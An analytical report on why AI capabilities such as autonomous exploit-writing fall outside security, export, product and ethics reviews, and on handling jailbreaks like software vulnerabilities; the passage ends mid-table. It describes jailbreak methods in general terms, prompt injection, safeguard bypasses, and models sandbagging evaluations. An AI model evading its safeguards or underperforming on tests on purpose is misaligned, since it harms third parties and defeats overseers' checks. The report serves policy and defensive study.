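# Why AI capabilities fall through existing security and product review categories

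## What is a model capability, and what do existing reviews examine?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing code and answering scientific questions, and companies build it into many products. Its capabilities are the things it can do when someone prompts it suitably, adapts it or gives it tools, whether or not its developer intended them. Some capabilities are dangerous if misused. For example, a model that writes good software can also help write malware.

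Companies and governments reviewed risky technology long before today's AI models existed. Software firms check code for security weaknesses before release. Export authorities control which goods and technical information may go to which countries. Product regulators judge whether medical devices, machines and consumer goods are safe, and ethics committees approve research on people. These reviews start from a code release, a transfer, a product with a purpose, or a study with participants. A capability that a model picks up in training may not take any of these forms, so it is unclear who should examine it and when.

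### How a model acquires abilities that nobody specified

In ordinary software engineering, a programmer decides what a program should do and writes the instructions for it. General-purpose models instead learn from examples, through a method called deep learning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers spend weeks or months feeding the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. When the model makes a mistake, such as predicting the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using selected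 examples, human ratings of its answers, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

A developer chooses a model's training data, network design and measure of success, but does not specify every skill the model will learn. A model can predict the next line of a computer program more easily if it has learned how programs work, and it can then use that knowledge for other tasks. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. Developers train other capabilities, such as coding, on purpose, but they cannot list beforehand everything that skill at coding will enable a model to do.

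In 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5 on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The model outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this task.

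### Finding and exploiting flaws in software

The clearest example comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use to break its security, and an exploit is code or input that uses that weakness. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes what an earlier Anthropic model could do with both.

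They placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and then either reported a bug with a demonstration exploit or concluded that there was none. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any machine running it that responds over TCP, the internet's basic connection protocol. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

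Another test measured how often models could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," the team writes, attributing them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

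The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own evaluations, in which the model discovered and exploited vulnerabilities autonomously and carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. This work would take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access. Whether a model shows a capability usually depends on the request and the tools as well as on the model.

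Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the second did more to shape Anthropic's release decision. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete chain. Anthropic therefore gave the model first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers who maintain critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, also treats the two skills separately in its assessment of the public evidence. It addresses sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Their objection does not count against the capability itself, because the harm a capability does once it is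 available also depends on who has access and how well others defend themselves.

Defenders want this ability for much the same reason as attackers, since both must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Defenders also write exploits as part of their job. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to learn which weaknesses matter, and a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements that made their model better at exploiting vulnerabilities also made it better at patching them.

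Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end, citing the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that bombards a program with random inputs and watches for crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer only reports a crash and leaves a skilled person to build the attack, while Mythos Preview can often build the attack too. Carlini and colleagues also accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more in the long run. They note that defenders in critical sectors, unlike attackers, need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it. They add that broad restrictions on security-related requests would hamper defenders too.

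### Capabilities, features, safeguards and vulnerabilities

A feature is something a developer specifies and builds. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with components such as a chat interface and web access. Engineers could remove a feature like web access by changing the code around the model. No comparable piece of code contains Mythos Preview's skill at exploits. Models store what they have learned in a highly distributed way, and researchers often cannot isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour.

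A safeguard limits the use of a capability without removing it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the version for general use, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In tests that involved no attempt to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive security tasks, because the safeguards blocked access to capabilities it shares with Mythos 5.

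A capability is also different from a vulnerability. The 27-year-old flaw is a vulnerability in OpenBSD, and OpenBSD's developers can repair it. The model's ability to find that flaw does not depend on any defect in the model.

### Weights, access and testing

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the network's design, make up a working model. They fit in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model with all its capabilities. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers can track a model's source code by ordinary methods, but that its final weights exist only after training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

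With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers. Users send requests and receive answers through a website or a programming interface, but they don't have access to the weights. The provider can therefore watch for misuse, close accounts and change the safeguards after release.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on many X-ray images to make it better at reading them. Someone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests.

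Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to find out what a model can do. The results depend heavily on how much effort testers put in. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside testers got some models to show more hacking ability than pre-release tests had found, by adding software that helps a model plan and use tools. A model can also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Failing a test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. High scores can also mislead if the test questions were in the training data.

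A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards were meant to block. Some are elaborate, while others only put a harmful request into the past tense or split it into small steps that each look innocent. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent all jailbreaks and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that they can be caught before anyone uses them at scale. A successful jailbreak gives the user access to a capability the model already had.

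### Four families of review

Since 2023, several AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks. Unlike the four older families of review, these frameworks start from what a model can do.

| Review | Trigger | Unit of review | Question for the reviewers | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development lifecycle | New software, or a material change to it | The code release, including its design and components | Does the product meet its security requirements, and could an attacker break it? | Fix the flaw, test again, hold the release |
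| Export classification and licensing | A transfer of goods, software or technical information to another country or to a foreign person | The export: the item, its recipient and its destination | Which entry on a control list covers the item, and does this transfer need a licence? | Obtain a licence, meet its conditions, do not send the item |
| Product safety review | A product offered for a particular purpose or placed on the market | The product in its intended and foreseeable uses | Is the product safe enough for those uses and, for some products, does it work? | Change the design, add warnings, stay off the market, recall |
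| Research ethics board | A plan for research on human subjects | The study, as its protocol describes it | Are the risks to participants low enough and justified, and will participants give informed consent? | Change the protocol, do not begin, suspend the study |

A secure development lifecycle is a set of security tasks attached to each stage of making software. Companies mostly set and enforce these tasks themselves. Microsoft, which introduced its version about 20 years ago, divides the work into requirements, design, implementation, verification and release, with staff training beforehand and incident response afterwards. At the requirements stage, teams ask whether the application will collect sensitive data or accept input from untrusted sources. Later, a reviewer other than the programmer reads the code and can block it, automated tools scan it for common flaws, and testers try to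 break in. New features and material changes go through a final security and privacy review before release. A model that finds vulnerabilities would be useful at several of these stages.

Export classification means deciding which entry on a control list, if any, covers an item, and so whether sending it to a given person or country needs a licence. The United States has two main sets of rules, one administered by the State Department for weapons and defence-related technical data, and the other by the Commerce Department for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Both cover information as well as goods, so an engineer who emails a controlled drawing abroad has exported it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* shows how much depends on the recipient. Sending a piece of technical information to a Canadian in Canada may need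 no licence, while sending the same information to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Giving it to a South African inside the United States may be a deemed export, because the law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country.

Much of product safety law depends on intended use, the purpose for which a maker offers a product. If a company sells software for detecting tumours in scans, that purpose makes the software a medical device in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration can demand evidence that it is safe and effective before it goes on sale. Most ordinary consumer goods need no such approval. Their makers must make sure they are safe, and the authorities respond with warnings or a recall if a product on sale proves dangerous.

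Research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards, protect the people whom researchers study. The US system took shape in the 1970s, after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to observe the disease. Under the federal rules, a human subject is a living person with whom a researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information or biological samples the researcher uses. Researchers whose work needs a board's approval submit their protocol before they begin. The board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits, checks how the researchers will obtain consent, and can suspend a study under way.

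## Why can a dangerous capability pass a secure development lifecycle?

A model with Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits could pass every stage of a secure development lifecycle. Software companies already run this process, it deals with computer security, and its reviewers can hold up a release. But it relies on the assumptions that a specification says what the product should do, that the product is the target of an attack rather than the means, and that engineers can locate a fault and patch it. All three assumptions fail for an ability that a model picks up in training.

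Two well-known versions are Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which the company's own development teams must follow, and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which companies can adopt voluntarily. NIST's framework sorts its practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Suppose a developer put a model like Mythos Preview through both.

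### Requirements and threat modelling

Every product, service and feature at Microsoft starts with written security and privacy requirements. Teams base them on the data the product will handle, known threats, regulations and lessons from earlier incidents. The later stages depend on these requirements because reviewers check the code against them.

A team building an AI service can write useful requirements for most of its parts, such as that one customer must not be able to read another's conversations. For the model itself, the team might require good results on programming tasks. A model like Mythos Preview would meet that requirement, and the same skill would let it write exploits. Exploit-writing isn't in the specification, so nobody tests for it, and the product still meets the specification when the ability appears.

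The team could instead require that the model be unable to write working exploits. They would have to check this by trying to elicit exploits from the model rather than by reviewing code, and they would have no easy fix if it failed. Mythos Preview's skills at exploiting and patching vulnerabilities improved together, so removing one could well damage the other.

Threat modelling is the part of the design stage where a team works out who might attack a product, how, and what would stop them. Teams at Microsoft define the product's components and trace how they interact in important situations, such as logging in. They draw data flow diagrams to show what data moves between the components and through which ports and protocols. They then rate the threats by risk and add countermeasures to the product's requirements. They have to update the threat model as the product changes.

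A diagram for a hosted model might show the user's browser, the login system, the safeguards, the model, the storage that holds the weights, and the logs. An analyst following the arrows will ask whether someone could steal a password or copy the weights. The OpenBSD machine a user wants to crash is not on the diagram, because it is not part of the product. NIST's framework also focuses on threats to the product. Its design practice, which Booth and colleagues reproduce, concerns the security risks that "the software is likely to face during operation".

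This gap existed before general-purpose models. A fuzzer can pass a secure development lifecycle even though attackers use fuzzers. But a fuzzer's developers know what it does and can consider its misuse from the start, while the developer of a general-purpose model may learn only after training that the model is a powerful tool for attackers.

### Implementation, verification and release

During implementation, programmers write the code with approved tools that have built-in security checks. These checks help them avoid mistakes in the software that trains and runs the model. They don't affect the model's ability to write exploits, which would develop just as well if that software had no flaws.

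Verification is more thorough. Besides the human review, Microsoft uses automated tools to look for passwords left in the source code, weak encryption, unsafe settings and vulnerable open-source components. Fuzzers send malformed data to the product's interfaces, and internal and external testers regularly try to break into the company's online services. These checks could find serious problems in an AI service, but they would not show that its model can break into other people's systems.

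The weights are harder to check than the code. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. They recommend scanning models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors, and testing them again after any retraining. They also list red teaming as a suitable form of testing, defining it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. A tester who gets a model to write an exploit for Firefox may have found a flaw in its safeguards, but not if the developer has lifted those safeguards for authorised defenders, because the model is then doing what its users want.

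Microsoft (2026) told customers in April that it planned to build advanced AI models into the SDL to identify vulnerabilities. The lifecycle can therefore come to use the same skill at finding vulnerabilities that it fails to flag in a new model.

Companies that build on someone else's model have a related problem. A retailer that adds a model to its customer-service assistant will treat it as a third-party component. Booth and colleagues advise such a company to verify the model's integrity, provenance and security, and to test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use. The retailer could do all of this well and still not know that the model can write exploits. It has little reason to check, since its main worry is that a customer will trick the assistant into revealing data or granting a refund.

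After a build passes its reviews, Microsoft releases it to larger and larger groups, or "rings". The development team gets it first, then all Microsoft employees, then outside users who have signed up for early releases, and finally everyone. The build stays in each early ring for several days, including periods of heavy use, so the company can see whether it is stable.

Anthropic also released Mythos Preview in stages, but it chose the first outside users because they maintain critical software. In a ring system, a build moves to the next group once it proves stable. The ability to write exploits doesn't make a build unstable, so it wouldn't stop the build from advancing. Releasing such a model to the second ring would also be a large step, because it would give that ability to every employee, including those without security training.

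### Response after release

NIST's framework has a full set of tasks for responding to reported problems. The developer investigates the report, assesses the risk, fixes the vulnerability and looks for its root cause. It then searches the rest of the software for similar vulnerabilities and changes its development process to prevent new ones. This works well for the OpenBSD flaw because the developers can correct the faulty code and send out an update.

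If someone reports that the model wrote a working attack on another company's product, an investigation would trace the attack to the model's general programming skill and find no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can't patch that skill, and it can't repair the other company's product either. Each vulnerability the model finds goes to the response team for the affected product, but the model can still find others.

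Booth and colleagues do adapt the response stage to AI. They recommend that organisations account for the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and set criteria for when to stop using one or return to an earlier version. Withdrawing a hosted model would end access to the dangerous capability and everything else the model does, but it would not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. The criteria are also part of the tasks for responding to vulnerabilities, so somebody would first have to decide to treat the capability as a vulnerability.

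Booth and colleagues also recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs to detect possible security and performance issues. This monitoring is more useful here, because the same logs could reveal a user who keeps asking for exploits. An analyst who looks only for abnormal behaviour by the model could miss this, because a competent answer to a clear request is normal. The analyst would also have to study the user's behaviour.

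NIST has begun to include misuse in this stage. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and it published the findings in November. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harms from misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to security incidents and may create new resources to help model developers prepare. These changes would help developers deal with misuse after it occurs, but a release review would ideally catch it earlier.

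### The tasks that NIST added for AI models

In July 2024 NIST published SP 800-218A, a supplement that adapts its framework to generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Booth and colleagues wrote it for organisations that develop models, build software on them or buy that software. They keep most of the framework's tasks, attach recommendations to many of them and add six new ones.

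| New task | What the organisation should do | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Monitor software in the development environment for suspicious activity and other issues | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect the data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning the model from unauthorised access and changes | High |
| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights and configuration data from unauthorised access and changes | High |
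| PW.3.1 | Analyse the data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it | High |
| PW.3.2 | Track where the data came from, and record which data has no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data to make the model better at resisting attacks | Medium |

None of these tasks involves finding out what the model enables a user to do, and the recommendations attached to the older tasks do not address this either. For threat modelling, Booth and colleagues suggest threats such as poisoned training data, prompts that overload the system, supply chain attacks, theft of the weights and malicious code in a model's outputs. The last of these comes closest to the exploit-writing example, but their remedy is to clean or encode the outputs so that unauthorised code does not run. This protects a system that receives the code by accident,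 but does not stop a user who asked for the code from running it against someone else.

The supplement does refer to dangerous capabilities in its glossary, which takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from a 2023 executive order. One example in that definition is a model that enables powerful cyber attacks by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such use. A developer would need to test for the capability to know whether its model qualifies, but none of the supplement's tasks includes that test. Because the supplement also covers generative AI in general, a developer could follow every recommendation without finding out whether its model meets the definition.

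Part of the explanation is scope. Booth and colleagues leave out the deployment and operation of AI systems, which is when users make their requests. They also limit the supplement to cybersecurity risk, so it does not cover a model's ability to help design a dangerous biological virus. This limit does not obviously exclude exploit-writing, which is a cybersecurity risk to other people. The supplement's tasks miss exploit-writing because they are meant to protect the model and the systems that contain it.

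### Microsoft's AI guidance and NIST's newer drafts

Microsoft (2026) announced in February that it was expanding the SDL to cover AI. The company accepts that traditional threat models fail to account for some attacks on AI systems. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The expanded SDL covers six areas:

- threat modelling for AI
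- monitoring of AI systems
- protection of sensitive data in AI memory
- identity and access controls for AI agents
- model publishing
- shutdown mechanisms

Model publishing is the area most likely to include a capability check. Microsoft describes it only as creating processes for releasing and managing models, which allows such a check but doesn't require one. The announcement briefly mentions misuse as a risk that grows when AI tools change faster than people's norms for using them. Microsoft promised practical guidance on all six areas "in the coming months", and the details of that guidance will matter more than the area names.

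NIST has two related projects under way. The first adapts SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI through control overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular technology. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five planned uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, but the newest document on the page is still an outline from January (NIST, 2026). It covers predictive AI, such as systems that assess loan applications, rather than general-purpose models.

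NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay for AI developers that would link the security controls both to SP 800-218A and to a separate draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. This would put advice on misuse next to security controls that many organisations already follow. NIST says the overlay depends on available resources.

NIST's second project addresses attackers' use of AI more directly. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft organised around securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues recognise that AI can help attackers discover exploitable vulnerabilities, move faster and succeed with less skill, and they advise organisations to make their own systems more resilient. This advice is useful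 to a hospital that expects attackers to have something like Mythos Preview, but the developer of such a model must instead decide whether to release it and to whom.

The profile is unfinished. Public comments closed in January 2026, and NIST (2026) scheduled a working session in April to help shape the next draft. NIST originally announced a fuller public draft for 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, currently lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

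Two NIST drafts from November 2026 deal separately with attacks on AI agents and with what models enable people to do. One, which NIST (2026) announced on 9 November, classifies the attacks and ways to limit the damage. In the other, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for public comment on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. A reviewer would need to know how much uplift an exploit-writing model provides, but NIST is working on uplift outside the software framework.

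### Where the lifecycle works well

Protecting weights from theft is a software security task that also limits who can use a dangerous capability. A thief who copied Mythos Preview's weights could use the model without Anthropic's account checks and filters. Booth and colleagues recommend storing the weights separately from the training data and giving people and programs as little access as possible, and they suggest that organisations consider preventing all human access. Further measures include encryption, approval by several people, and environments with no network connection. Microsoft holds that weights and training data need the same level of protection as source code.

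The benefit depends on the developer wanting to keep the weights secret. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring the confidentiality of weights only for closed models. A developer who publishes its weights can still follow the advice on integrity, for example by signing the file so that people who download it can detect tampering. Everyone who downloads the genuine file still gets the dangerous capability intact.

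Tracking the origin of training data also fits the lifecycle well. In Microsoft's example, an attacker poisons the training data of an identity-checking system so that it accepts anyone who presents a picture of a raccoon with a monocle. Records of where data came from and checks for tampering make such an attack harder and help investigators find its cause. These measures would not have prevented Mythos Preview's skill at exploits, which grew out of general improvements in the model.

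The lifecycle also covers the code around the model, including many of its safeguards. Engineers can specify, for example, that every request to Claude Fable 5 must go through its classifiers, then test whether a forgotten interface bypasses them or a crash switches them off. Conventional software testing is good at finding such faults once somebody has decided that the capability needs a safeguard.

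Code that a model writes for a product can go through the same checks as any other code. Booth and colleagues expect developers to examine all source code for vulnerabilities before use, whether or not a model wrote it. Microsoft applies the SDL to engineering work that its staff do with AI.

These successes support the approach in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that draws on more than 1,200 resources. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* argues that AI models are software systems at their core, and that organisations should use existing processes wherever possible, changing or expanding them where AI requires it. This is good advice for the guide's main audience, companies adopting AI, because they need to protect their systems and data and the lifecycle was built for that. The developer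 of a new general-purpose model also needs to know what strangers could do with it, and treating the model as software does not answer that question.

### Do misuse cases already cover capability?

Someone defending the lifecycle could reply that threat models can already include harm to people outside the company. Software engineers describe a product's normal uses in "use cases", and some also write "misuse cases", which describe what a hostile person might do with it. The designers of an email service, for instance, might consider a spammer who opens a thousand accounts. The spammer's victims may have no connection to the company.

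A team could likewise write a misuse case for an AI model in which a user asks it to find a flaw in another company's server and build an exploit. The team could then list account checks and classifiers as countermeasures. Nothing in Microsoft's or NIST's methods forbids this, and Booth and colleagues let organisations choose among several forms of risk modelling and encourage them to adapt the tasks to their needs. Threat modelling can therefore include attacks on third parties, but current guidance from both organisations concentrates on attacks against the system itself.

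The harder problem is knowing which misuse cases to write and how seriously to take them. The designers of an email service can work through the ways to abuse it because they know that it sends email, but the designers of a general-purpose model do not yet know all that it will be able to do. The misuse case "an attacker uses the model to write exploits" would have applied to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview did far better in the Firefox experiment. The team could not have concluded from that misuse case that Mythos Preview called for a much more cautious release.

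To learn that, the team had to test the trained model. Test results make a misuse case much more useful, because the team can attach them to it, choose countermeasures and check that the countermeasures work. Booth and colleagues suggest updating risk modelling periodically for later versions of a model, which would be a natural time to repeat the tests.

Even then, the team has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and most of that risk falls on people outside the company. Microsoft's and NIST's methods include steps for rating and reducing risks, but they don't specify a level of exploit-writing skill at which a team should stop a release. Some AI developers set such levels, called capability thresholds, in their frontier safety frameworks.

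A company could connect capability testing to its existing secure development lifecycle. Microsoft already requires reviewers to check every threat model for accuracy and completeness before a product's release. If it also required the threat model for any new general-purpose model to include capability test results, a reviewer could refuse to approve a threat model that omitted them.

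## Can a jailbreak be handled as a software vulnerability?

A jailbreak is more like an ordinary software flaw than the capability behind it is, because it defeats a safeguard that the developer built and can usually strengthen. Software companies have spent decades developing ways to receive reports of flaws, rank them and warn the people affected. Their reporting process would suit jailbreaks well, but their identifiers, severity scores and patches suit them less well because they assume a defect that exists in a particular version of a product and that users want fixed.

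### From private report to public notice

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately and keeps quiet for an agreed period while the maker prepares a fix. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. The CERT/CC centre has done this since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

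A confirmed flaw usually gets an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that numbers known vulnerabilities so that everyone can refer to the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and many of them are companies that cover their own products. Under its assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, often reserves an identifier once it has confirmed the problem, and arranges publication with the researcher when a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place.

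Security teams also rate the flaw from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The maker then releases a patch and a public notice listing the versions users should replace.

This process can work for flaws that involve AI. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private discussion. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The record in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page of a public vulnerability database, lists the affected versions. A customer running version 17.8 could fix the flaw by upgrading to 17.8.2.

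Prompt injection has its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 vulnerabilities that refer to it. In the GitLab case, the attacker obtained someone else's data, which is a traditional security breach. With a jailbreak, the user gets forbidden help from the model, and any harm comes later, usually to a third party.

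### Does a jailbreak qualify for an identifier?

The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 normally exposes no stored data and doesn't interrupt the service, but it does break a rule that Anthropic set for security reasons, so it arguably falls under the second part of the definition. The product's numbering authority, which is often the developer, makes the first decision on whether it qualifies.

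OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through separate safety channels. Most jailbreaks would be excluded anyway, because OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, not to faults on its own servers. That rule is sensible for ordinary faults, since customers can't install fixes on servers they don't run.

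NVIDIA argues that vulnerability identifiers should be assigned to the frameworks and applications around a model, not the model itself. If an attacker uses crafted queries to extract training data, NVIDIA considers the model to be behaving as expected and expects the surrounding system to provide the defence, for example by monitoring queries. It applies the same argument to jailbreak prompts. The argument is persuasive for products like GitLab, whose engineers can repair the application without changing the model. It is less helpful for downloaded weights, because the person running them decides what the surrounding system contains.

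In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), who work at the software company Red Hat, give a different reason for separating security vulnerabilities from safety hazards. They say a vulnerability is present from the time someone writes the code, while a safety hazard can change as the model runs and as society's expectations shift. For example, some output offends one group but not another. They recommend separate, parallel processes for the two, but accept that the line between them often blurs. A jailbreak that produces a working exploit is close to that line, because the exploit is dangerous whether or not anyone finds it offensive.

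Even a willing numbering authority would find a jailbreak hard to record. The CVE Program is running a pilot for numbering authorities that do frontier AI research. Under its requirements, a good record needs reproducible evidence, a product identified by its repository or download, and the most useful available information about affected versions.

### Reproducing and fixing a jailbreak

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A tester can therefore make many attempts and report a success rate or a cost. FAR.AI, a research organisation that Gleave leads, used cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini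 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

A model that resists jailbreaks in one test may still fail elsewhere. Days after FAR.AI published these results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave pointed to a universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of harmful requests) that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Identifying the affected versions is a bigger problem. A provider can retrain the filters on a hosted model without changing its version number, so a jailbreak that worked on one version may later fail on the same version. The jailbreak may also work on models from other companies. Ordinary software has a similar problem when many products include the same faulty library, but engineers can search for the library and list those products. With a jailbreak, someone has to test each model to find out whether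 it is affected.

The developer then has to fix the jailbreak. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, which led the US government to restrict the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier within about two weeks that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

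A good software patch removes the faulty code, usually without taking away anything users need. The classifier left Fable 5's underlying capability in place, and users lost some legitimate help. Such filters can still make attacks much harder. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI jailbroke every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. For jailbreaks, it makes more sense to measure the effort an attack takes than to mark each flaw as open or closed.

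Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Many people also fail to update ordinary software, but they generally have a reason to update because an unpatched flaw puts their own data at risk, whereas someone who downloaded a model to write malware is better off keeping the old version.

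Public notices also work less well for jailbreaks. GitLab used its notice to tell customers what to install, but users of a hosted model have nothing to install. A detailed notice could help attackers if the fix is incomplete or the technique still works on other models.

### Scoring one jailbreak in two ways

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that lets anyone with an ordinary account get a hosted model to write working exploits for many kinds of program. The jailbreak works on nearly every attempt. The exploits are good enough to save experts a lot of time, and no other available tool can produce them. The researcher has told only the developer.

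The GitLab record uses CVSS version 3.1, which starts with a base score with two parts, exploitability and impact. Exploitability depends on how the attacker reaches the product, how complicated the attack is, what access it requires and whether anyone besides the attacker has to act. Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the simplest case, the scorer adds the two parts and rounds up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If the impact is zero, the base score is zero.

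The hypothetical jailbreak works over the internet, is simple to carry out, needs only an ordinary account and involves no other person. These characteristics give an exploitability score of 2.835. The impact score depends on how the scorer interprets the safeguard's failure.

| Interpretation | Calculation | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The service has lost no confidentiality, integrity or availability | Impact is zero | 0.0 (none) |
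| The service has lost some integrity | 2.835 + 1.412 = 4.247 | 4.3 (medium) |
| The service has completely lost integrity | 2.835 + 3.595 = 6.430 | 6.5 (medium) |

The first interpretation is the most natural, since the service still runs and nobody's data has leaked. A jailbreak that could help someone break into thousands of companies would therefore score zero. CVSS has an optional adjustment for whether exploit code is in circulation, but it multiplies the base score, so it can't raise a score of zero. CVSS also allows for effects beyond the vulnerable product, so a scorer could try to count damage to other companies' systems, but that damage happens only if the user later runs an exploit against a target.

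Under the other two interpretations, a jailbreak that produced only a beginner's guide to hacking would get the same score, because CVSS doesn't measure how useful the model's answer is to an attacker.

Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners to draft four criteria for assessing jailbreaks, which it announced on 30 June 2026. It then published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

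| Criterion | What it measures | The hypothetical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
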